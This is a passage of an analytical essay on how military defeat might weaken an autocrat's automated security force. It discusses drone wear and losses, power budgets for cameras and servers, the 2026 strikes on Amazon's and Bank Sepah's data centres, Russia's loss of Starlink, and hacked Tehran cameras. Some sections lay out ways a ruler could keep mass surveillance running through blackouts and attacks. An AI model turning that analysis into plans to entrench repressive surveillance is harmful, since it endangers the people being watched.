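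A worn-out battery may still work, though. DJI's *Smart Battery* explains that battery lifetime is usually defined as the number of charge cycles before a full charge falls to 80 per cent of its original level. At that point a drone that once flew for 54 minutes still flies for about 43. If a ruler ran out of new batteries, patrols would get shorter and drones would fail more often for months before the fleet stopped flying. Mechanics could also keep one drone in the air with parts from several broken ones, which counts as replacement in the model.

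There seems to be no published figure for maintenance staff per police drone or robot, so it is unclear how many mechanics a ruler would need. As a rough estimate, if a service takes one technician one day and technicians work 220 days a year, servicing 20,000 drones once a year would take about 90 people. If the drones flew day and night and needed a service every three weeks, it would take about 1,600. The real workforce would be larger, because these estimates leave out crashes, docks, software and the people who make the parts. It could still be far smaller than the police force it replaced, which would make it easier for the ruler to pay and watch, but would also make each technician who walked out harder to do without.

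DJI recommends that owners send aircraft back to the factory for the 300-hour and 900-hour services. For most rulers, that factory is abroad. Local technicians may be able to do this work, but perhaps not to the same standard.

Ground robots may need help more often than drones. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes a 2015 trial in which a wheeled robot doing a security job ran for 28 days without a serious failure or an unplanned visit from an expert. Then its motors stopped responding to commands, a fault later fixed by a software update. If a fleet of 20,000 robots did no better, experts would face about 700 breakdowns a day. Robots have improved a lot since 2015, and this was a research machine, so the figure is a poor guide to how many repairers a police force would need now. But the trial shows why robots that seldom break for good may still need people all the time, including some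 who understand their software.

### An opposition that can shoot back

The loss rate for police drones stays low only while the opposition lacks weapons that can reach them. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fixed-wing drone for the cost of a Daewoo Lanos* (2026) reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance drones costing $40,000 to $80,000 each could once survive hundreds of hours of flight. Since Russia began using interceptor drones, they may survive only one flight or a few. Commanders increasingly have to choose between probably losing a drone and not using it. A ruler with few replacements would face the same choice if his opponents had interceptors, and any drones he kept on the ground would not help him control a crowd.

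Interceptors can be much cheaper than their targets. Powers notes that the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, puts the cost of the interceptors it funds at under $2,000 each. In August 2026 Ukraine brought down a record 24,000 Russian copter drones, or one a day for every 1.5 kilometres of front (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*). Ukraine's army had years of practice and foreign money, and an urban opposition would bring down far fewer.

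Opponents might be able to deplete a ruler's fleet by bringing down drones on only a small share of flights. If they had brought down one police drone in every hundred flights in West Palm Beach, the city, which has three docks, would have lost 42 drones over its 4,200 flights. If each drone flew once a day, the same rate would remove about 30 per cent of a fleet a month and reduce the illustrative ruler's 20,000 machines to 5,000 in under five months.

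A jammed drone, however, may be undamaged and fly again the next day. Armies also find ways round jamming. Molloy describes how Ukrainian and Russian drones moved from two main radio bands in 2023 to a range too wide for jammers along the front to cover, and how some now trail a fibre-optic cable that radio jammers cannot affect. A ruler with working factories could copy these methods, but one who has just lost a war might have to keep using his existing drones with their original radios.

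The ruler could also use machines that work without a radio link. Frey and colleagues observe that legged robots in combat need enough autonomy to do without a human in control, because an enemy can jam radio signals. An opposition that relied on jamming could therefore push the ruler towards machines with no operators, and so remove some of the last people who could refuse an order.

### Replacing machines during a war

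Russia builds about 2,000 jet-powered strike drones a month and still holds roughly 10,000 older ones with piston engines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*, a Ukrainian account that cites the news agency RBC-Ukraine. These drones are no use for policing, and Russia has not lost the war. But the figures suggest that a government can stockpile machines while using them up in a long war, as the endurance view requires.

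Iran's government says it went further and expanded production under bombing. On 11 July 2026 the acting defence minister, Majid Ibn al-Reza, told members of parliament that Iran had tripled its capacity to make drones during the American and Israeli attacks that began on 28 February. Europa Press' *Irán asegura que triplicó su capacidad de producción de drones* (2026) reported this from the state news agency IRNA. The state channel PressTV's *Production of drones tripled in war of aggression against Iran* (2026) said instead that output had tripled. Capacity and output can differ, because a factory may have room to build three times as many drones but lack the parts. In October a ministry spokesman claimed that capacity for weapons in general had reached two and a half times the pre-war level, in PressTV's *Weapons production capacity reaches 2.5 times pre-war level* (2026).

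No outside count seems to confirm any of these multiples, and a government under attack has strong reason to exaggerate. Independent reports give some support for a quick recovery, but not for a tripling. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran boasts tripled drone production as faction reportedly opposes US deal* cites reports from May that about half of Iran's drone capabilities had survived and that, according to intelligence sources, the country was rebuilding its arsenal much faster than expected.

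In the model, the speed of recovery depends heavily on whether output really tripled, as claimed. If a ruler's stock was steady before the war, bombing halved it, and losses then returned to 2 per cent a month, tripled output would restore the stock to its old size in about 11 months. With output at the pre-war level, the stock would take more than six years to reach nine tenths of its old size. A victor who wanted to keep a beaten ruler weak would therefore have to monitor the factories as well as count the destroyed machines.

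### How many machines are enough

M is the least certain number in the model. Nobody seems to have measured how many drones or robots it takes to suppress a population, and the answer must depend on what the ruler wants them to do.

A ruler needs few drones to watch a city. Los Angeles police drones can cover two miles in roughly two minutes from launchpads around the city, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. At that speed, about 45 well-placed launchpads would put every address in the city within two minutes of a drone. West Palm Beach has one dock for every 40,000 people, and at the same ratio a country of 90 million would need 2,250. Each drone goes to one emergency at a time, and a police officer usually follows it. Even so, a ruler might be able to watch a large country with a few thousand drones, as long as most of it stayed quiet.

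A ruler needs more machines than are at work at any moment, because some are always charging or under repair. The Los Angeles police own 17 ageing helicopters and keep at least two in the air for around 20 hours a day. A larger share of docked drones can be in the air. On DJI's figures, two can take turns so that one is always flying, though that leaves few spares for breakdowns. Hangzhou's traffic robots work about nine hours a day. So a minimum of 5,000 machines might mean 2,500 on duty at any moment, or far fewer if they are unreliable.

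Protests in many places at once probably raise M more than anything else. A ruler with 5,000 drones can send 500 to one restless city and overwhelm it. If a hundred cities rise in the same week, each gets 50, with perhaps half of them in the air. A lost war could set off such simultaneous protests, since the whole country hears the news on the same day. Defeat can therefore raise M while it lowers the stock. The illustrative calculation leaves this out because it holds M at 5,000.

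The mix of machines matters as well. The Beijing patrol with the robot dogs had two of them, 18 driverless vehicles and 15 vehicles with crews. A force like that can lose both dogs with little effect, but without the crews nobody could arrest anyone. A ruler who needs several kinds of machine is limited by whichever kind runs short first, and one with 20,000 machines in total could still be short of the few hundred that carry weapons.

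Fear could make M much smaller than this suggests. People do not know how many drones are working or what the cameras can recognise. If they believe that a drone overhead will lead to their arrest the next morning, a handful of drones may keep a whole district indoors. That belief most likely has to come from earlier arrests or killings, but once people hold it, the ruler can keep control with fewer machines than it took to create it.

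Surveillance should deter people less as crowds grow. If the surviving machines can identify 1,000 protesters in a day and police later arrest all of them, each person's risk of arrest is one in two in a crowd of 2,000 but one in 200 in a crowd of 200,000. Many people who would stay at home at the higher risk may accept the lower one. A few machines might therefore be enough to stop a protest from starting but far too few to end one that has started. Armed drones would change this calculation, because a single attack can frighten everyone within earshot, including people no camera has identified.

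Defeat could also change how many working drones people think the ruler has. A population that has watched the enemy destroy the army's drones may conclude that the police have none left, even if they have plenty. People could just as easily overestimate the number. A ruler with 500 working drones could fly them over the main squares every evening and let people assume that thousands more are in their docks. The victorious enemy may know the real number better than the ruler's subjects do, and could decide whether to tell them.

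## Electricity and data centres

A power grid failure would affect all of a ruler's machines at once, unlike wear. How much this hurts the ruler depends on how long each kind of machine can run on stored power and how much fuel the rest would need to keep running.

### What stops when the grid fails

If the public grid failed everywhere at once, the machines would stop in stages. Street cameras without batteries would shut off immediately. Drones already in the air could stay up for a little under an hour, according to DJI's figures, and a robot dog could walk for two to four hours. After that they would need to recharge, but the charging points would have no power. A ruler with 27 fully charged drones could watch one square for a day by flying them one after another.

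Mobile masts last longer, since most have batteries that run them for a few hours and some have generators. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, mobile service got worse through the afternoon as the batteries ran down. In a similar blackout, drones and robots that report over the mobile network would lose their link at about the time the masts' batteries ran down, even if they still had power, and so would police officers and informers who use ordinary phones.

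In a blackout, data centres usually keep running longest. Their batteries take over at once, diesel generators start within about a minute, and operators commonly keep a day or two of fuel on site. A ruler's servers might therefore be running normally on the first night but have very little to process, because the cameras that send them data have stopped.

These are typical figures for civilian equipment, and a ruler who expected a war could improve on all of them. Wartime blackouts are also often partial. Many Ukrainian cities have had power for some hours a day under published schedules, and a ruler's drones could keep operating on such a schedule. On DJI's figures, a charger with four hours of power could charge eight or nine batteries.

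### A power budget

An invented but plausible force gives an idea of how much electricity a ruler would have to find.

| Equipment | Assumed use | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 cameras | 10 watts each | 1 MW |
| 10,000 drones and ground robots | 1 kWh a day each | about 0.4 MW |
| 1,000 AI servers | 10 kW each | 10 MW |
| Total | | about 11.4 MW |

The assumptions are close to the ratings of real equipment. The most common standard for powering a camera through its network cable supplies at most about 13 watts. DJI's newer docked drone has a battery of roughly 150 watt-hours, so 1 kWh a day allows six or seven full charges. That is about a quarter of the energy needed to keep one drone in the air around the clock. A large robot dog would probably need more. Nvidia rates its DGX H100, a server with eight AI chips, at up to 10.2 kW.

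Running all this for a day takes about 274 megawatt-hours. A diesel generator produces around 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so generators would burn roughly 70,000 litres a day. That is about two road tankers of fuel, and a month's supply would fit in an Olympic swimming pool.

This is very little for a state. Iran's electricity demand peaked at around 80,000 MW in summer 2024, about 7,000 times as much. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2 in the United States, has an estimated 946 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is more than 80 times the whole power budget, including cameras and drones.

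The budget leaves out some large items, though. Cooling might add 4 MW to the servers' 10. The mobile network could use more power than anything in the table. If the machines needed 10,000 masts at 2 kW each, which is also an invented figure, the masts would use 20 MW. The total would then be about 35 MW, which would take about 210,000 litres of diesel a day to generate. That would still be less than a two-thousandth of Iran's peak demand.

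A ruler with any fuel at all could probably find enough to keep the security systems running while the public went without. Getting the power to the right places would be harder. The servers may be in a handful of buildings that already have generators, but the cameras are on poles all over the country, and giving each one a generator would be impractical. A battery and a small solar panel could keep a 10-watt camera going, since it needs only 240 watt-hours a day. Equipping 100,000 cameras this way would take time and money before the war. A ruler could instead equip only the few thousand that overlook main squares, stations and junctions, and accept that the side streets would go unwatched.

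If some power stations survived, the ruler could take the easier option of rationing electricity in favour of the police. Grid operators can usually switch districts on and off separately. But police buildings seldom have a district to themselves, so supplying them also means supplying their neighbours, unless engineers have built separate lines.

On the return-to-people view, each of these arrangements needs someone who could refuse. But the arrangements need few such people. Two tankers a day, for example, take only a few drivers, and a ruler can pay them very well.

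### Which jobs need a data centre

The servers account for almost nine tenths of the illustrative power budget. Without them, the cameras, drones and robots would need only 1.4 MW, which generators could supply with around 8,500 litres of diesel a day. The electricity needed therefore depends heavily on which security jobs require a data centre and which can run on the machines themselves.

On-board computing is enough to fly a route, avoid obstacles, notice a person in a closed street or spot a rider without a helmet, as Hangzhou's traffic robots do. It may also be enough to recognise faces. Face-recognition software typically reduces a face to a few hundred numbers, which take up about two kilobytes. The faces of 90 million people would therefore fill some 180 gigabytes, which fit on a fingernail-sized memory card. AI software for a given task has also tended to need less computing over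 time, so more tasks should move on board.

A camera working alone still has no access to what other cameras have recorded. Following one person across a city means combining sightings from many places, and working out who organised a protest may mean searching weeks of video and phone records. Both require collecting the data somewhere. A camera that has lost its connection also works from an old list of wanted people. Someone could bring it a new list on a memory card, but updating thousands of cameras this way would mean climbing up to each one.

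Losing the data centres would therefore damage tracking more than patrolling or shooting. The ruler could still send armed drones over a crowd but would find it harder to learn who had organised it or where to find them. That could push the ruler towards more indiscriminate violence, or back towards human informers, who can choose to withhold what they know.

Armies already depend on central systems. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield-management system on the public cloud, which consists of computers that a commercial provider rents to many customers. The American military's Maven Smart System runs on Amazon's cloud. Until 2026, nobody had physically attacked commercial cloud data centres.

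### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attacks on Iran began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's regime, said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether these buildings were used for any military work.

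AWS had prepared for losing a building. It divides each of its regions into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that losing one data centre would matter relatively little to Amazon because others in the same zone can take over. Losing several, he said, could leave too little capacity for all the work. The sites also had spare power, water and network connections. Their guards, fences and alarms could keep out intruders but not drones.

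The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that many customers lost service even though they had spread their systems across zones, as the standard design called for. Three large Emirati banks reported outages, and Careem, an app for taxis and food deliveries, went down.

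Much of the harm came from the response to the strikes. Fire-suppression systems soaked equipment that the explosions had missed, and cooling failed. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers and that others were damaged. Fourteen racks is a tiny part of a large data centre, so the flooding, cooling and power failures may explain more of the outage than the destroyed servers.

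Estimates of the recovery time kept getting longer. On 2 March AWS said it expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). But a day later AWS reported progress at the UAE sites. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month, AWS said both the UAE and Bahrain regions still could not support customers' applications and would need several more months.

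On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore customer data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what the backup design could withstand. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, and does not seem to have announced a full reopening of either region since.

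Most customers of the damaged data centres restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Careem moved its operations overnight.

This case is the best evidence so far for the fragility view. It shows that a few hits on large shared sites can defeat a careful backup plan, and that repairs can take more than half a year. Amazon also planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and could buy chips freely, advantages a beaten ruler would lack. But Amazon may not have hurried, because its customers had gone elsewhere, the war was still going on, and a rebuilt site might have been hit again. A government whose survival depended on one building would presumably work faster, and might do without fire insurance and orderly cabling.

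### The strike on Bank Sepah

Automated forces would need no wages, but every security force today has people in it, and their pay also goes through data centres. Much of the pay of Iran's soldiers and the IRGC goes through Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank. Iran had merged other lenders into the bank, so a failure there would affect more people. Two of those lenders belonged to the Basij, the militia that Iran uses for internal security, according to Central Banking's *Iranian central bank announces takeover of militia-owned banks*.

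Early on 11 March 2026, a missile destroyed a Bank Sepah building in Tehran. Iran International, an opposition outlet based in London, reported in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) that the bank was processing military salaries at the time. The Jerusalem Post called the building a data centre and expected the damage to stop the bank from paying salaries for a period. The semi-official Iranian news agency Mehr instead described an administrative building, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026), and Iran's foreign minister spoke of a branch full of employees. The building may have held both offices and servers.

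The missile's effect is hard to separate from that of the problems around it. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted Bank Sepah's online services the day before, and the bank's cards still worked after the strike. Two days later, members of the police's Special Units Command received notice of problems with their pay. This was the third late payment of the year for these units, according to Iran International's *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Some army personnel had gone unpaid for a second consecutive month, so their pay problems must have begun before the strike.

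The same sources said that some members of the special units then refused to attend pro-government gatherings, which disrupted deployments in some major cities. If that is true, it is a small example of what the return-to-people view predicts, because an equipment failure made people less willing to serve. However, staying away from a rally is a much smaller act of disobedience than refusing to disperse a protest. Some senior commanders accused the IRGC of using the bank's crisis to weaken the police. When too few payment systems work, somebody has to decide who gets paid first, and that can evidently set one part of a security force against another.

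On 5 April a new network failure left Bank Sepah unable to pay IRGC personnel and military officials, according to Iran International's *Bank Sepah outage disrupts salary payments to Iran’s IRGC personnel* (2026), which again cited unnamed sources. Paying in cash would have been difficult too, since Fortune (2026) described long queues for newly issued banknotes, which quickly ran out. In early July, after another cyberattack on the banks, the central bank said that payment systems were working normally (IntelliNews, *Iran central bank says no new disruption after banking cyberattack*, 2026).

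By October the IRGC was again failing to pay its troops, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. He attributed this to a different cause, the American naval blockade, which he said had kept Iran from exporting at least $25 billion worth of oil (Ma, 2026, *Iran is running out of money and can't even pay its troops*). Cooper was commanding one side in the war and had reason to stress the blockade's success. But inflation near 90 per cent and unpaid pensions for retired officials also point to a shortage of money, which repairing data centres would not fix.

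The strike on the bank therefore seems to have worsened delays in pay that also had other causes. No published figures show how many soldiers and police went unpaid because of it, or for how long.

### Copies and smaller sites

Bank Sepah had suffered worse nine months earlier, when a cyberattack on 17 June 2025, during Iran's 12-day war with Israel, corrupted the data at its main data centre. Engineers switched to the backup site and found the same damage there. They restored basic card services after three days by rebuilding the system from partial backups kept offline. Full recovery took ten days. This account comes from Hamidreza Amouzegar, an engineer at Dotin, the company that helped with the recovery, as reported in Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025).

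They used a portable data centre in a suitcase, which Dotin calls Samsonite. It can handle card payments for short periods without the main network, and it processed more than 60 million transactions during the recovery. Pasargad, another bank hit by the same attack, already had one installed and restored limited services a day before Sepah.

Sepah's ten days was much quicker than Amazon's six months, mainly because the attackers wiped Sepah's data but left its machines intact. The two cases suggest that an offline copy matters more than a backup site. Amazon's zones were close enough together for attacks on a single morning to hit two of them, and Sepah's backup site shared whatever weakness let the attackers into the first site. An offline disk in a cupboard avoids both problems. A ruler's list of wanted people could survive almost any bombing this way, though the ruler would still need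 working servers to search the video archives.

Moving the data abroad protects it from bombs at home. Estonia keeps copies of essential government data in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy, and Ukraine expanded its digital public services while Russia was bombing it. RUSI cites both as evidence that relying on data centres inside one country is less resilient. But both countries had friendly states to turn to. A ruler who has just lost a war may find few states willing to host the secret police's files, and would have to trust the host with the names of informers. The machines would then also depend on an international connection, which outsiders could cut and which Iran itself largely shut off for ordinary users in 2026.

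Some of Amazon's customers could not move to data centres abroad, because laws required them to keep their data inside the country. According to Christian, they had to wait out the failure. An autocrat can quickly repeal such a law, but only copies made before the strike would help.

Spreading the servers over small sites would keep them in the country and make them harder to disable together. Chapple pointed out that large data centres are hard to hide. The illustrative ruler could split the 1,000 servers among 50 ordinary buildings, with 20 in each. Each site would draw about 200 kW, which a generator on a trailer could supply, and use around 1,200 litres of diesel a day. Each site could analyse video from the cameras nearby. The arrangement would be poorly suited to training a large new AI model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly at high speed, but a ruler trying to survive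 the next six months has little need to train one.

Small sites cost more to run per server and need more technicians, guards and fuel deliveries. They must also be connected if the police want to track someone from one city to another. A ruler has to build them before the war, when a single large data centre looks cheaper and more impressive. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE was considering underground data centres six months after the strikes.

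The cases suggest that defeat could disable a centralised surveillance system for months, but that a ruler with offline copies, small sites and on-board computing could avoid most of the disruption. None of these precautions is technically difficult, but it is much less certain that a given ruler would take them, especially if officials are as unprepared as Kallenborn suggests.

### What a blackout does to everyone else

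Civilians depend on the grid far more than the illustrative police force does. Without it, water pumps stop, sewage backs up, food and medicines spoil, and hospitals run on generators until the fuel is gone. The bombing of Iraq's grid in 1991 had similar effects. A large hospital may draw about a megawatt, so the 70,000 litres of diesel that would run the ruler's machines for a day could instead supply about 11 such hospitals for the same period. A ruler willing to put the machines ahead of hospitals could keep the cameras on for a long time while people died.

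In a blackout, the opposition's phones and the mobile masts would both stop working within about a day. People could no longer use them to share videos of a shooting or agree on a place to meet. Most would have to spend their days looking for water and food. If the police kept their own radios and generators, the blackout could leave the ruler stronger relative to the crowd, even with fewer machines working.

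A blackout can also cut off state television and bring people into the streets, where they can talk to their neighbours. Darkness makes ordinary cameras less useful, though thermal cameras can still detect people. The police may also be busy. During New York's 1977 blackout, looters emptied shops across the city and police arrested more than 3,000 people, but the much larger blackout of 2003 passed fairly calmly there. A blackout could therefore raise or lower the minimum force a ruler needs.

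People might be angry at the enemy who bombed the power stations or at the ruler who started the war. Seeing a police station with its lights on while the rest of the city is dark could turn their anger towards the ruler.

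## Networks and services that outsiders can cut off or take over

An undamaged, fully charged drone can still be useless or even dangerous to its owner if someone else controls its link, software or data. A supplier can weaken a force at once by withdrawing a service its drones need, such as a satellite connection. A manufacturer can lock the software, or stop updating it, which weakens the force slowly. An enemy can also break into the system and use it while the owner thinks it is safe, since every machine may still work normally.

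### Russia's loss of Starlink

In February 2026 the Russian army in Ukraine lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX. This is the best-documented wartime withdrawal of a service, and the army had come to depend on the network. SpaceX never officially supplied Russia, but Russian units got terminals through grey-market dealers, who opened accounts in the names of people in third countries. The Insider's *No connection* describes how units used the terminals to send video from scouting drones and to guide small groups of infantry. Some soldiers mounted terminals on horses. From late 2025 Russian operators also steered strike drones through Starlink at targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front.

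On 27 January one of these drones reportedly hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing six people. Ukraine's government then arranged two restrictions with SpaceX. By 31 January, terminals were losing their signal when they moved faster than about 90 kilometres an hour. Within days, only terminals on a Ukrainian whitelist worked. Reported dates for the cut-off range from 1 to 5 February, probably because it came in stages.

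The clearest effect was on the drones. Rubikon, Russia's elite drone centre, had regularly posted videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines, but The Insider found none from after the start of February. A source in a Ukrainian unit also reported far fewer Russian reconnaissance flights.

The effect on the fighting as a whole is harder to measure. Combat engagements averaged around 180 a day in January and February. Ukraine's general staff recorded 338 on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week, so the fall was from an unusually violent day to a roughly normal week. Ukraine also counterattacked in the south. One calculation put the ground it retook at more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, and a more cautious one at 49.

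Russia advanced 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.8 a year earlier, according to *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think-tank that tracks the front daily. ISW thinks Russia's loss of Starlink contributed to the slowdown but was not the main reason. It also credits better Ukrainian planning, more strikes on Russian supply routes and a campaign, under way by August 2025, to kill Rubikon's drone operators.

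Later figures fit this judgement. Russia advanced only 1.2 square kilometres a day in July, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026). By then the army had had five months to find substitutes for Starlink. If losing Starlink had been the main cause of the slow advance, the pace should have picked up as substitutes arrived, unless they were very poor.

The cut-off was as sudden as a mutiny and disconnected thousands of undamaged terminals at about the same time. This supports the fragility view's claim that machines can fail together. But it did not disarm the Russian army, which kept attacking despite losing coordination and one valuable kind of drone.

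### What the Russians used instead

By 9 February Russia was delivering its own satellite terminals to the front in large numbers, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser cited in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), a report by the Polish think-tank OSW. These terminals use satellites in much higher orbits than Starlink's, so the signal lags. Soldiers complained that the dishes lost the signal whenever the wind moved them, and that setting one up required a code they could only get online. The dishes were also easy to see. The Atlantic Council reported that some units put large antennas on the roofs of high-rise buildings, where they quickly became targets.

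Other units went back to radios and field telephones, or laid fibre-optic cable. Relays on fixed-wing drones could extend a radio network, but the Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales* notes that such relays are soon overloaded by the data that drones produce, and that most drones must recharge after about three hours.

Some Russians tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals for them. A group of Ukrainian hackers posed as brokers, collected almost $6,000 in fees and learned the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals. So an army that has lost a service can do itself further harm by trying to get it back.

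Russia is also building its own version of Starlink, called Rassvet ("dawn"). It launched 16 satellites in March 2026 and another 16 in July. By the end of August, 12 of them were reportedly giving Russian forces up to an hour and a half of connection a day over Ukraine (ISW, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026*, 2026). Ukrainian military intelligence said in November that Russia was already using the network to guide strike drones more accurately (Militarnyi, *Russia Already Using Rassvet Satellite Communication System Over Ukraine*, 2026). A third batch was in orbit by 4 December (Vivdych, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*, 2026).

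Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, estimates that constant service over Ukraine would take at least 200 to 300 working satellites. At three batches of 16 a year, Russia would need four to six years to launch that many, even if none failed. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia's Starlink rival falls short* that several have already failed, and that none of the 30 in orbit in mid-November had reached its planned height. Few states have Russia's experience of launching satellites, so most rulers would have to keep renting satellite service.

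### Why police at home are less exposed

A ruler's police would probably suffer much less from a similar cut-off. *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) quotes Ilya Abishev, a military analyst with the BBC's Russian service, as saying that the shutdown hurt front-line units most, because command centres and rear facilities could use cables or fixed satellite dishes. Police mostly work in places that resemble the rear. City cameras can use cables, and drones and robots can use mobile networks run by domestic companies that the ruler can give orders to. Losing satellite links would affect police mainly in deserts, mountains and border regions, or after a long blackout had shut down the mobile masts.

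The Russian government also made its army's problem worse by tightening internet censorship at about the time the army lost Starlink. ISW judged that the censorship and the loss of Starlink each made the other more harmful. Soldiers had turned to civilian apps such as Telegram because the state's own communications system was still not fully functional after years of testing and hundreds of billions of roubles, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A ruler who cuts off the public during a crisis can easily cut off soldiers and police too, if they rely on the same apps.

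### Locked and outdated software

SpaceX's speed limit on Starlink terminals is a software lock. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* calls it a kill switch. The limit disconnected a terminal on a fast drone but left an identical one in a trench working.

Remote locks can also disable stolen machines. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealership in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The people holding the harvesters couldn't start them because somebody had locked them remotely, though they could still sell them for parts.

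There seems to be no public case of a manufacturer locking a government's police drones or robots during a war. A manufacturer could do this by sending an update, making the machines check their licences with a server abroad, or building in an expiry date. Keeping a drone off the internet protects it from a hostile update but not from an expiry date already in the software, and a drone that has to check its licence may stop working because it is offline.

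Refusing to update a machine does less immediate damage. A camera with five-year-old software still films the street, but hackers keep finding flaws in old software, and nobody fixes them. Sanctions have made it hard for Iran to get current hardware and software, so pirated copies of Windows are common there, which makes the country easier to hack (Kang and Mednick, 2026, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*). A ruler who blocks updates for fear that one will lock the machines has the same problem. Trusted engineers could inspect every update before installation, but someone has to employ them, and they might miss something.

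### Tehran's cameras

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, an airstrike killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two anonymous sources told Associated Press reporters Kang and Mednick that Israel had tracked him with the help of Tehran's own street cameras. One source said Israel had had access to almost all of the city's traffic cameras for years.

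Iran's government put up tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to protests. Conor Healy, research director at the surveillance publication IPVM, said the systems authoritarian states build to secure their rule may also make their leaders easier to find and kill. Scores of senior Iranian officials have died since Khamenei's death, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*.

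Nobody outside the operations can say how many of these deaths depended on the cameras. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, said such killings also use undercover agents and bugged conversations. He thought cameras mattered mainly because they let officers confirm they had found the right person.

Iran's leaders had plenty of warning that outsiders could break into their surveillance cameras. Hackers leaked footage from Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, and another group said in 2022 that it had broken into more than 5,000 cameras around the city. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel reportedly used cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, injuring the president. That September, a senior member of parliament said publicly that Israel controlled every camera at the country's intersections. According to Moser's *Iranian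 general claims Israel, US spy via Tehran surveillance cameras*, an Iranian general has also claimed that a 2022 cyberattack on a steelworks began with its camera network. If he is right, hackers can use a badly protected camera to attack other systems as well as to spy.

The break-in led to the loss of the regime's leader, but it did not necessarily weaken the police. Copying a camera's video leaves the original feed intact, and Israel had good reason to keep the cameras running. Protesters want them disabled. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists that has also traced Iran's use of Russian face-recognition software, describes a video of a hooded man climbing a pole to smash a camera. A foreign enemy and a domestic opposition may both want a regime to fall, but the enemy may prefer to leave in place the cameras that police use to find the opposition.

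An enemy that could control the camera system as well as watch through it might switch off a whole city's cameras during an uprising. An enemy that controlled armed drones might use them to attack their owner. The public accounts of the Tehran break-in don't suggest that Israel did anything like this. Doing so would reveal the break-in, so an enemy could probably do it only once, and would have to value helping the uprising more than the intelligence it could still gather by watching.

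No public report seems to establish whether Iran kept, changed or switched off its cameras after Khamenei's death. The hack in Iran led Russia to disable working cameras of its own. Its security services switched off a video system meant to protect the country's leaders, according to NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. سريفاستافا and ميلر (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مخاوف استغلال كاميرات المراقبة المرورية للتجسس*, an Arabic version of the same report, say that the services shut down only parts of it.

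Switching off the cameras near a few palaces and offices would hardly affect the policing of a large city, but switching them all off would take away the police's main means of finding people. A ruler who moves around a lot, or who has hundreds of officials to protect, would find it harder to limit the shutdown to a few streets.

Moving the cameras to a network with no internet connection would help, but the security engineer Paul Marrapese pointed out to Kang and Mednick that a single disloyal insider can still compromise it. A ruler who replaces thousands of police officers with cameras has fewer people who might betray him, but each of them could do more damage. A soldier who refuses to shoot makes little difference to a garrison, and other soldiers can see him refuse, whereas a technician with the right password could give an enemy access to every camera in the capital and keep coming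 to work for years without anyone noticing.

### Iran's domestic internet

Iran's government had prepared better for losing its connection to the outside world. Since about 2010 it has been building the National Information Network, a domestic internet that can keep running when the state cuts foreign connections. *From Coercion to Code*, an article in Middle East Quarterly, describes how officials can block a single platform, slow down one region or shut off a protest hotspot while banks, government services and approved apps stay online. Iranians need some of these apps for banking, schooling and official paperwork, and the state collects user data through them.

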